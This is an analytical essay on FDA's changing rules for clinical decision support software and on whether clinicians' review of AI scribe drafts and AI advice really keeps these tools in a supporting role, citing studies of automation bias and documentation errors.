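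In its 2022 guidance, FDA interpreted the recommendation criterion as four conditions. The software had to offer information and options, and it could not provide a specific output or directive, support time-critical decisions, or replace or direct the professional's judgment. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) pointed out that the bars on specific outputs and time-critical decisions were new. The text of the guidance is available in a transcript, Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), whose title gives the wrong year.

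FDA based both restrictions on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It reasoned that a user who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than a user who sees a list. Urgency makes this worse by leaving less time to think. FDA applied the rule on specific outputs to predictions as well as advice, so it regarded software as a device if it reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease or gave a risk score for a particular disease.

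Not everyone saw a reversal. Colin Rom, who worked on innovation policy for the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, told MedTech Dive that the policy was "much the same as its draft guidance" and consistent with FDA's risk-based approach. Rom was describing the policy as a whole, and a hospital group may not have felt the change as software makers did. But the lawyers could name new conditions that a company selling a risk score would have noticed.

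On 6 January 2026 FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA deleted the passages on single outputs and risk scores, and moved the discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions to the review criterion. It kept the rule that a specific output or directive fails the recommendation criterion. But under a new policy of enforcement discretion, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", provided the software meets all the other criteria.

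Software that offers a doctor several suitable treatments can be exempt. Software that gives only one treatment is a device. FDA does not act against its maker if that treatment is the only appropriate one, but it may if others would also have been appropriate.

The version of 29 January, which is still in force, makes one small correction to that of 6 January. FDA had removed the bar on time-critical decisions from its main account of the recommendation criterion but left a reference to it further on. The Polsinelli lawyers noticed this on 8 January and suggested that it might be an oversight, and FDA deleted the reference in the 29 January version. The correction changes very little, because FDA still holds that software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion, and the examples at the back of the guidance still describe urgent functions as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

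### One heart-risk program and its variants

FDA's first example under the new policy is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure, and the result of a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone the heart releases under strain.

The inputs are separate measurements that doctors commonly use, so the program meets the criteria on signals and on medical information. Its user is a professional, and its maker can explain the calculation well enough for the user to review it. But its output is a single prediction about one patient, which fails the recommendation criterion. In 2022 FDA would have called this prediction a risk score and applied all the device requirements to the program. In 2026 the program still fails the criterion, but FDA does not enforce those requirements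 against it.

Suppose the maker changes only the period of the prediction, so the program estimates the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The inputs are the same and the arithmetic may be similar, but FDA says it would regulate this version. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act at once, and FDA assumes she will not stop to study how the program works.

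FDA would also regulate a version that keeps the long prediction period but adds genomic data whose relevance to the prediction nobody has established. A doctor can judge whether the program has given smoking sensible weight, because decades of research connect it with heart disease, but she can't do that for a genetic variant that no accepted source has tied to the condition. FDA does accept some software that uses genetic information, such as a program that identifies approved treatments after a doctor enters the mutation found by an authorised lung cancer test.

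Each of these results is reasonable alone, but the cases between them are unclear. FDA does not say whether it would regulate a prediction for the next week or the next month. In another example, it permits estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but regulates predictions of death during surgery or the hospital stay that rely on near real-time measurements. It also regulates software that uses daily readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need admission to hospital, but gives no time period for the prediction. If a program used BNP and blood pressure to predict heart failure admissions over the next 60 days, its maker could cite the heart-risk program to argue that FDA would not regulate it, and a competitor could cite the admissions program to argue that FDA would.

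The line also does not depend on how serious the decision is. An estimate of a patient's chance of surviving a year after a lung transplant could affect whether that patient has the operation, and a badly wrong estimate may be fatal. Yet FDA does not apply its device rules to the software as long as professionals review the output and its data are of an accepted kind. The policy is defensible if the main danger is that doctors lack time to think, but much less so if they can't tell that the number is wrong even with plenty of time. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think FDA has often been too strict with low-risk software, raise a similar worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to users, but a maker outside device regulation does not have to show those studies to FDA before selling the software.

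### When is only one option appropriate?

The new policy depends on the term "clinically appropriate", which FDA has not defined. Lawyers at Polsinelli note that the guidance gives no method for judging whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. The law firm Covington raises the same objection, as does Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026).

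One of FDA's seven examples partly answers this. Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The idea is usable, but FDA attaches no figure to it, and a one-in-fifty chance matters more for meningitis than for a cold.

The other examples fit the policy less well. One program recommends a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Several antibiotics would work for many infections, and doctors choose among them by cost, side effects and local resistance. Another program drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, taking the patient's preferences into account, and it seems very unlikely that only one plan could be appropriate. A cardiovascular risk figure is not an option, so asking whether it is the only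 appropriate one hardly makes sense.

FDA's seven examples suggest a broader working rule than the sentence they illustrate. In each, the software uses ordinary clinical information, the decision is not urgent, and a professional considers or reviews the output. A maker that relied on the examples would probably be safe in more cases than one that relied on the sentence, but FDA could still apply the sentence as written.

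More fundamentally, the policy depends on a professional judgment of the kind Abbott described, because deciding whether only one treatment suits a patient requires applying general knowledge to a particular case. If a program shows a doctor one drug because the others are unsuitable, the program has already ruled the others out. She can disagree, but she has to think of the alternatives herself. The software's legal status could even change from one patient to the next, as the same program recommends a single treatment for a patient with no alternatives and for another with three.

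Lawyers have also disagreed about what the policy means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) told clients that even software with a singular recommendation "can be considered non-device" decision support. Arnold & Porter listed the heart-risk program among functions that "could satisfy Criterion 3". Gonzalez and Newberger, and Covington, think such software still fails the criterion but FDA has chosen not to enforce the consequences. FDA's wording supports this second reading, because it describes the approach as enforcement discretion and repeats that a specific output fails. Both readings give the same answer to a company deciding whether to launch a product next month, but they would differ if FDA later decides to enforce the criterion.

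### How firm the boundary is

Software that meets all four criteria is protected by statute. To regulate it again, FDA would ordinarily need to issue a formal order under section 520(o)(3), with evidence of likely serious harm and time for public comment. Software that relies on enforcement discretion lacks this protection. FDA could withdraw that policy by revising its guidance again, then start enforcing rules that had applied to the software all along.

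FDA can revise its guidance quickly. In January 2026 it published a new version without first inviting public comment, although it had finalised the 2022 guidance after considering comments on the 2019 draft. Under its own regulations, FDA must normally invite comments before issuing Level 1 guidance, unless it decides that doing so is not feasible or appropriate. It evidently treated the January revision as Level 2, which needs no advance consultation. Arnold & Porter doubted that a change of this size belonged in Level 2, and thought that opponents might challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make policy. The firm also suggested that the choice of Level 2 could instead show that the revision changed less than the publicity implied.

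People may comment on any guidance at any time, but FDA does not have to act on the comments until it next revises the document. Doctors and patients' groups therefore had no organised chance to object to the risk-score policy before it took effect. Companies that had paid to register and test risk scores under the 2022 rules had no such chance either, and they now face competitors who don't have to do the same.

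A risk-score maker's regulatory position has changed even though its software has not. Under the 2019 draft, the maker had some prospect of being left alone. From September 2022, its software was a regulated device. Since January 2026, the software has been a device that FDA does not pursue, provided that its score resembles the approved examples. This is the reverse of the failure in the update test, where a product changes but keeps its old label.

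Defenders of the 2026 policy reply that the 2022 guidance was the unstable element. The statute refers to software that supports or provides "recommendations" to a professional. It sets no minimum number of options and contains no ban on risk scores or urgent decisions. Covington reports that FDA appeared to put significant weight on the plural, and that many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. Critics included the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for health. The plural is weak support for FDA's reading, since under a general rule of federal law, plural words in statutes also cover the singular unless the context shows otherwise. The review criterion also refers to reliance on "any of such recommendations", which fits a program that makes only one.

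The 2022 rule could also produce bad software. For a pregnant woman with syphilis, penicillin is the only treatment that doctors recommend. A program that told her doctor this would have given a specific treatment output, so its maker would have had to register it as a device or add alternatives that the doctor should reject. Covington describes this as the practical difficulty with the old policy, which seemed to require a list of options in every situation, even when good practice allowed only one. The extra options don't improve the doctor's judgment, and a hurried reader might choose one of them. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and others also feared that companies would deliberately limit what their generative AI products could do to avoid regulation.

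FDA's evidence for the old rule was also thin. Cooley points out that FDA supported its concern about automation bias with a single publication from 2004, before smartphones were widely used. FDA's footnote cites a conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support systems. The paper is some evidence for worrying about urgent decisions, though it was presented at an aerospace conference. It is weaker evidence that a doctor who isn't rushed will accept a single recommendation but question a set of three.

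The reply is persuasive about the 2022 policy but less so about the present one, because FDA did not adopt the critics' reading of the statute. If the critics are right, software that gives one recommendation can be exempt by law, and there is no requirement for FDA to waive. If FDA is right, it has decided not to regulate software that Congress chose to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why FDA had not widened its interpretation instead, and noted that FDA remains free to withdraw its policy. That freedom has some value when the technology is changing fast and nobody knows how many errors unregulated risk scores will cause, but it means makers can't tell how long the policy will last.

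Anyone could apply most of the old rule by counting the options on the screen, so it did well on the agreement test, though it forced makers to do absurd things. The new rule gives better results for the woman with syphilis, but only if the people applying it agree on what a good doctor would recommend.

### Generative AI and the next revision

The January revision contains almost nothing specific to AI, although Makary announced it as a step for AI. Covington notes that FDA did not explain how it would treat chatbots for clinicians, or software that writes referral letters or renews prescriptions. A chatbot is especially hard to assess under the four criteria because its maker does not fix the form of its answers. If a doctor asks about the same patient twice, it may list four possible diagnoses the first time and name only one the second. It might also do both in one conversation if the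 doctor asks for its best guess.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the FDA paper proposes to judge risk along two dimensions. The first is what the software does, on a scale from providing information to acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

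This approach treats supporting a decision and making one as the ends of a scale. A one-year survival estimate would score high for consequences even though nobody has to act on it today. Rules based on the scale would match the danger more closely than rules that count options or hours. But the paper concerns software that already counts as a device. FDA acknowledged that some or all uses of generative AI in health care might fall outside its focus, and did not say which. The four criteria, with their current mix of exemption and discretion, therefore still determine whether a tool is rated on the scale.

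The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has since put draft guidance on generative AI among its main priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away. FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general came years before the main guidance documents.

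## Whether a professional's review keeps a tool in a supporting role

The review criterion in US law rests on an argument that makers and buyers also use for AI scribes and insurers' software. They hold that a tool only assists as long as a qualified person checks its work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A professional reviews the tool's output before it affects anyone.
2. The review is real. She has the time, information and skill to notice a mistake, and she is free to reject the output.
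3. If she could have rejected the output and did not, the decision is hers.
4. So the judgment stays human, and the tool merely assists.

A signature does not prove that the professional exercised independent judgment. The naviHealth staff may not have been free to disagree with the software, and a doctor with fifteen unsigned notes at seven in the evening may not have the time.

Even a professional who properly reviews a tool's draft may not make the whole decision herself. She can correct every false sentence and still accept, without noticing, what the draft includes and leaves out.

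### "Competent human intervention"

FDA relied on this argument in a draft software policy that it published in 1987 and revised in 1989. The agency proposed to leave much medical software largely unregulated if there would be "competent human intervention" before the output could affect a patient's health. A doctor would use her own judgment and experience to check and interpret the program's results. Diagnostic programs of the period mostly applied rules that experts had written, so a doctor who doubted a conclusion could, in principle, follow the rules that led to it.

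FDA never finalised the draft policy and withdrew it in 2005. According to BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*, FDA recognised that medical software had advanced enormously since 1989. FDA also removed the draft from its website, which left companies "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device.

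Congress revived the idea in 2016 in a stricter form. The old policy required only that a competent person could intervene before the program affected the patient, while the decision-support exemption also requires the maker to intend that person to be able to review the basis of each recommendation.

### What FDA asks for now

One of FDA's examples shows what it thinks a doctor needs to review a tool's recommendations. The software lists follow-up options for a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, based on the patient's age and average number of steps per day. The maker explains how the software collects the step counts and how the algorithm uses them. The output compares the patient with others of similar age and severity and marks days with missing counts. A doctor who knows that her patient spent two weeks at home with a broken toe can discount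 the result.

FDA adds that some makers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. This is the closest FDA comes to asking for evidence of what reviewers do. Otherwise it looks at what the maker discloses and whether the user would have time to consider that information.

A professional's review does not keep a tool in a supporting role when the decision is too urgent to leave time for that review. For example, FDA regulates software that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to tell the doctor whether to start a particular drug. Even if the maker displayed every input and cited every study, the doctor would still have only minutes to treat the patient.

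FDA connects this to automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the doctor follows bad advice, such as a recommendation for the wrong drug. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her, such as when she misses a dangerous potassium result that nothing has flagged. FDA holds that urgency increases automation bias, so it considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible.

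There is now much better evidence on automation bias than the 2004 paper that FDA cites, although little of it concerns urgency.

### How much clinicians change AI drafts

Hospitals can most easily measure review by counting edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Sandra Taylor, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of their 7,545 notes. In the median note of those 960, the physician changed 9% of the words. Physicians signed 143 of the 960, or 14.9%, without changing anything. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed 69.3%.

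Other research also suggests that most clinicians edit AI drafts, usually lightly. In Harvey (2026), clinicians reported that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them.

In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Purnendu Bala (2026), an analyst at a medical billing company, takes the unedited notes at Davis as a sign that doctors are ceasing to check. Bala argues that a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep a doctor alert, while one that is right 95% of the time tempts her to skim. This is plausible, but the 14.9% of notes signed unedited is weak evidence for it. Physicians in the same pilot rated 356 drafts for errors and found none in 68% of them. The two samples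 differ, but a careful reader could easily have signed one note in seven without changing it.

Heavy editing isn't proof of careful checking either. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about why they changed drafts. Some edits corrected serious mistakes, such as a draft that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's and drafts that turned "possibly this" into a definite diagnosis. But the clinicians also cut wordy paragraphs, replaced colloquial phrases, and added details that insurers require for payment. One doctor might rewrite a third of a note for style and miss a wrong dose, while another might fix the only dangerous error by inserting "not".

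The interviews support one part of the human-review argument. A typist could not have made the important corrections, because they depended on knowing the patient or the disease. However, most interviewees used the scribe frequently, and only about 30% of the clinicians Guo and colleagues approached took part, so careful clinicians may have been more willing to talk.

Editing time is another measure of review, and the evidence on it is favourable. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same clinicians across 14 emergency departments. Among 164 clinicians who wrote both kinds, the median active editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 for ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians who signed drafts unread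 would have spent far less time editing. But Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the finished notes were accurate.

### Does review slacken with use?

If automation bias grows with trust, doctors' editing of AI scribes' notes should decline over the months. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer quoted by Healthcare Dive, warns that doctors may put less time and effort into review as they come to rely on scribes. This warning is not a measured result.

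The Davis pilot can't answer the question because it gives one set of editing figures for two months and does not compare early notes with late ones. Taylor recommends that hospitals monitor the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to detect a decline in vigilance. Kashiouris and colleagues followed use of the scribe for about a year after it became available. By the end of that period, 77% of active users were producing more than 40% of their notes with it, so reliance had grown, but the study did not report whether editing time per note changed.

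A falling edit rate would also be ambiguous. A doctor might change fewer words because she has stopped reading the drafts or because the vendor has improved the software and there is less to correct. To tell which, a hospital needs to know how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them doctors catch.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 AI drafts, and 50 of them (5%) contain an error that could affect a patient's care. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty drafts, 10 reach the record, and if they catch 50%, 25 do.

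The calculation multiplies the number of drafts by the share with errors and by the share of those that reviewers miss. In the better case, 99% of signed notes are free of such errors, compared with 97.5% in the worse case. A doctor would hardly notice the difference in her own work, though the worse case leaves two and a half times as many errors in the record.

The assumed error rate is close to a measured one. Physicians at Davis rated 356 drafts and found that 19 of them (5.3%) contained an error that posed a risk of serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include about 53 with such an error. The physicians were rating notes of their own visits and could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

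Measurements of how many errors reviewers catch are harder to find. *For the record*, a review of the technology for dentists and other clinicians, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. At that rate, six or seven of the 53 errors would remain. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of AI scribes' errors, because a language model's mistakes are as fluent as the rest of the note, whereas speech recognition mistakes often read as nonsense and are easier to spot.

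*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to the case of an AI scribe. It describes a check of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each worked from that draft, and five removed the false statement. The least experienced physician left it in. At that 83% rate, about nine of the 53 errors would remain, but a single error and six readers are consistent with a true removal rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

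*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a note, a diagnosis and a plan for a physician to approve. Here too, the supervising physicians consistently corrected details that the software had invented, but an independent panel that compared edited and unedited notes found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. One explanation is that the drafts were already good and many edits only shortened them. If so, the physicians did review the output, but the software did most of the diagnostic work.

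More accurate software can leave almost as many errors in the record when reviewers relax. Suppose a vendor cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, but reviewers then caught only 20% of errors instead of 80%. Eight errors would remain in every 1,000 drafts, compared with ten before. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about one faulty draft a week instead of one a day, so she would have much less practice at finding errors and more reason to expect none.

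### Why missing information is harder to catch

Two drafts from the Davis pilot contained errors that physicians rated 4 on a severity scale of 0 to 5. One included a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The other left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

The doctor reviewing the first draft sees the word "diabetes" and can compare it with what she knows. Nothing in the second draft prompts her to think of weight loss, and every sentence in it may be true. To find the fault, she has to recall the conversation and notice what is missing, which is harder if she has seen a dozen patients since. As *For the record* puts it, omissions require "recognising what is absent rather than correcting what is present".

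A missing item can also mislead the next reader as much as a false one. A doctor who sees no mention of weight loss will probably assume the patient's weight is steady. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they often had to add "pertinent negatives", symptoms the patient had denied, because the scribe had recorded only the symptoms that were present. Without them, the next reader can't tell whether the patient had no chest pain or the doctor never asked.

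At Davis, omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the rated drafts, while 11.5% contained invented information. The inventions were more often dangerous, with 9 of 41 rated 4 or 5 for severity, against 7 of 64 omissions. But if reviewers caught 80% of those serious inventions and only half of the serious omissions, about two inventions and three or four omissions would remain in the signed notes, making omissions the larger danger.

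Doctors add a good deal to AI scribes' notes when they review them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians reviewing 248 AI notes added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The median was 50 words added and none deleted per note. Some of the added material, such as test results, was probably never spoken, so the scribe couldn't have included it. The figures are still good evidence that these clinicians were filling gaps, but they don't show that the clinicians filled all of them.

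### When the AI gives advice

A doctor checks a note mainly by comparing it with what she remembers, but to check a diagnosis or a recommendation she has to work out the answer herself. Experiments that gave people deliberately wrong advice suggest that they often skip this step.

In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

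These results are alarming for the argument that human review keeps a tool in a supporting role, because the radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to read it. But the researchers supplied the "AI" ratings themselves, and a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust. The figures don't measure what share of errors radiologists miss in practice, but they show that even highly experienced reviewers can abandon a judgment they would otherwise have got right.

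A more recent randomised trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician, used a real chatbot. The 44 physicians, who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the ChatGPT suggestions for one group, while the other group's suggestions contained no errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it. Those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint that appears to describe the same trial, presents it as a test of whether trained physicians are vulnerable to automation bias even when using AI is voluntary.

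The newsletter AI-Rx gives what appear to be the trial's figures. The control group scored 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, with an 18.3-point gap in choosing the right leading diagnosis. The newsletter wrongly attributes the gap to "AI exposure", because both groups had access to ChatGPT and the trial compared good advice with bad. Part of the gap may therefore come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial shows that training did not remove the problem, but it cannot show whether training reduced it.

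The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study that did include a baseline. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, and that explaining an AI's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. This last finding complicates FDA's approach, which relies on explanations to make review possible.

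Other trials found no such deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted real patients' consultations with specialists. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's conclusions, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who worked without it. A classification program barely beat chance at telling the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that setting. It does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong suggestion, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway.

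Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Physicians who accepted its answers would have done about as well as the model.

Doctors check a tool's advice only some of the time. None of these experiments compared urgent decisions with unhurried ones, the comparison FDA's rule depends on. But the radiologists and the ChatGPT users were not treating emergencies, and wrong advice still lowered their performance. A real review therefore probably requires time to think, but having time does not guarantee one.

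### Clinicians' own notes contain errors too

Defenders of AI drafting reply that people also write bad notes, so it is unfair to judge the errors left in AI drafts against perfection. The emergency discharge study offers good evidence for this. Reviewers found six omissions in the 50 AI drafts, then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. The physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* concludes that the missing items were probably unimportant, though people and software may also overlook the same important things.

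*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* found that invented details were as common in g-AMIE's notes as in those of the human clinicians it was tested against. Copying text forward from older records can preserve mistakes for years, and in the study by Kashiouris and colleagues, 18.3% of ordinary emergency notes contained such text, compared with 9.4% of AI-assisted notes.

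The results of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* study of commercial scribes were clearly unfavourable to AI. But the graders scored the scribes' drafts, and a fair test would compare the notes doctors sign after reviewing a draft with the notes they sign after writing their own.

If that test favoured AI drafts, it would be a strong reason to use them, but it would not show that the tool merely assists. A drafting tool could be safer than a doctor because it does most of the thinking she used to do while writing. The law would then have to deal with a safe tool that has substantial influence, and the tool's safety would not make it clerical.

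A doctor's careless habit affects her own patients, but if a widely used AI scribe tends to drop a certain kind of detail, the same omission can appear in thousands of patients' notes. Each reviewer sees only a few of those notes.

### Making the checking better

How well people check a tool's output depends partly on its length and structure. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 notes, points out that longer notes are harder to review and make important information harder to find. It suggests more structured drafts, with each kind of information in a predictable place, and simple controls over length. A fixed line for allergies would help with omissions in particular, because a reader could see that the line was empty.

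The experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommend prompting doctors to confirm medications, doses and allergies, and setting deadlines so that they review notes while they still remember the visit. A scribe could also link each statement to the matching moment in the recording. That would let a doctor check "diabetes" in seconds, but it would do little to reveal the missing weight loss, because the note would contain no statement about it to link.

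*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* suggests reversing the roles, so that the doctor writes the note and the AI checks it. It notes that physicians do not reliably catch all transcription errors, and argues that they may lose diagnostic skill if they stop composing notes themselves. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* provides some support for this approach. Language models there flagged a median of 16.5 formal errors in each cancer guideline, as well as invalid scoring formulas and other mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They did this only when explicitly told to look for errors, and otherwise tended to repeat the mistakes in their sources.

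This arrangement fits a supporting role much better, because the doctor forms her own account before she sees the software's. But she would have to write the note herself again, which is the work that hospitals buy AI scribes to remove. Automation bias could also return in its other form, because if she gets used to the AI finding her mistakes, she may assume she made none when it flags nothing.

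A maker or hospital could measure how well review works, whatever the tool's design, instead of assuming that it does. Airport security already tests its staff by showing fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens and counting how many they spot. A maker could plant known errors, including omissions, in practice drafts and report how many of them doctors catch. The FDA could ask for this figure as part of the usability testing it already mentions, at least for software under the decision-support exemption. A hospital would have to run the test itself for an AI scribe that counts as administrative.

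## Whether summarising a patient's notes is clerical work

Before a doctor reviews an AI draft, the software has chosen which facts to include, which to put first and how to word them. This is clerical work if a competent secretary could make those choices, but if they take medical knowledge, much of what AI scribes and record summarisers do is not administrative, however well they do it.

### Four operations on clinical text

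Makers and hospitals use "documentation" and "summary" loosely for at least four operations: transcribing speech, reformatting a text, summarising a conversation and summarising a patient's whole record. A single product may do all of them, but some require far more choices than others.

| Operation | Selection | Order | Wording | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | None intended | As spoken | As spoken | Which word a sound was, and who said it |
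| Reformatting a text | None intended | Which heading each item goes under | Small changes, such as abbreviations | Whether an item is a report, a finding or a plan |
| Summarising a conversation | Which remarks to keep | Which problem leads | Everyday speech becomes medical language | What the speakers meant and finally decided |
| Summarising a whole record | Which documents, years and conditions to use | Which illness leads | New wording for other clinicians' notes | How events connect, and which of two conflicting entries is right |

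A transcript is correct if it records the words the speaker used. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic that transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, as a remark that the patient was having no fun. These are typing errors, which anyone who can replay the recording and spell the drugs could correct.

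Reformatting a clinical note can change its meaning, because a doctor takes the text under "history" as what the patient reported and the text under "examination" as what a colleague saw or felt. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, gave the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations to three commercial scribes. Two of the products wrote up telephone calls as if the clinician had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible. The note still described the rash in a physical examination section, which presented the patient's account as the clinician's observation.

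To summarise a conversation, software also has to work out what the speakers finally meant. In one of the consultations, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose an arm brace instead. Two of the products recorded the splint as treatment given. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists this among the predictable faults of AI scribes, along with misplaced emphasis. A better transcript doesn't guarantee a better summary. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the transcripts and notes of six products separately, and one product had a good transcript and an excellent note while another had an excellent transcript and a good note.

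When software summarises a whole record, selection begins before it writes anything. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Severance Hospital in Seoul that drafts preanaesthetic assessments, the background an anaesthetist reads before an operation. The hospital's record system had 2,201 kinds of form, and the team gave the software 989 of them after many meetings with clinicians and records staff. They left out forms that staff used inconsistently, forms without text, and those connected with referrals, palliative care or physical therapy. These exclusions are sensible for most patients, but for some, an anaesthetist might badly want to see the palliative care notes.

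### One consultation and three summaries

Suppose Mr Doyle, who is 58 and works in a warehouse, sees his doctor for more reflux tablets. He has had heartburn for years and ran out of tablets three weeks ago. He adds that for about a month his chest has felt tight when he climbs the stairs at work. "It's the reflux again, I reckon," he says. "It's worse after lunch." When the doctor asks what he does about it, he says he stops on the landing and it passes in a minute or two. He also mentions that he smoked until last year, that he coughs in the mornings, and that his father had a heart attack at 61. The doctor renews the tablets and asks him to see a colleague in two weeks.

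The colleague might read any of these summaries:

- The reflux summary: "Long-standing reflux. Ran out of tablets three weeks ago. Some chest tightness on the stairs, worse after lunch, which he puts down to reflux. Tablets renewed, review in two weeks."
- The heart summary: "One month of chest tightness on climbing stairs, which goes within two minutes when he stops. Ex-smoker. Father had a heart attack at 61. Reflux tablets renewed, review in two weeks."
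- The lung summary: "Smoked until last year and coughs in the mornings. For a month his chest has felt tight on climbing stairs. Reflux tablets renewed, review in two weeks."

Mr Doyle said everything in the three summaries, and all three mention both the tightness and the stairs. A reviewer who compared each sentence with the recording would pass them all.

A colleague who reads the reflux summary will probably ask whether the tablets have helped. The heart summary suggests angina, which is pain from narrowed heart arteries that typically comes on with effort and eases with rest, so she would arrange heart tests. After the lung summary, she might begin with a breathing test. She can question Mr Doyle again, and a careful doctor would think of the heart from the mention of stairs alone. But he will tell her it's his reflux, and the reflux summary will seem to support this.

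### Why the choice takes medical knowledge

The most useful detail in the heart summary is that the tightness goes when Mr Doyle stops. A typist told to halve the note would have no reason to prefer it to "worse after lunch". A doctor would keep it because she knows that angina usually eases with rest. She would also know that angina can be worse after a meal, so the detail that convinces Mr Doyle it's reflux doesn't rule out his heart. Which details are relevant depends on which diagnoses are possible, and working out the possible diagnoses is the part of the job that Abbott called diagnosis.

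What a good note contains also depends on who will read it. In Medical Economics (2026), the physician Robert Wachter says that an AI scribe should ideally write a rather different note for a cardiologist than for a primary care doctor, and that current products do this only a little.

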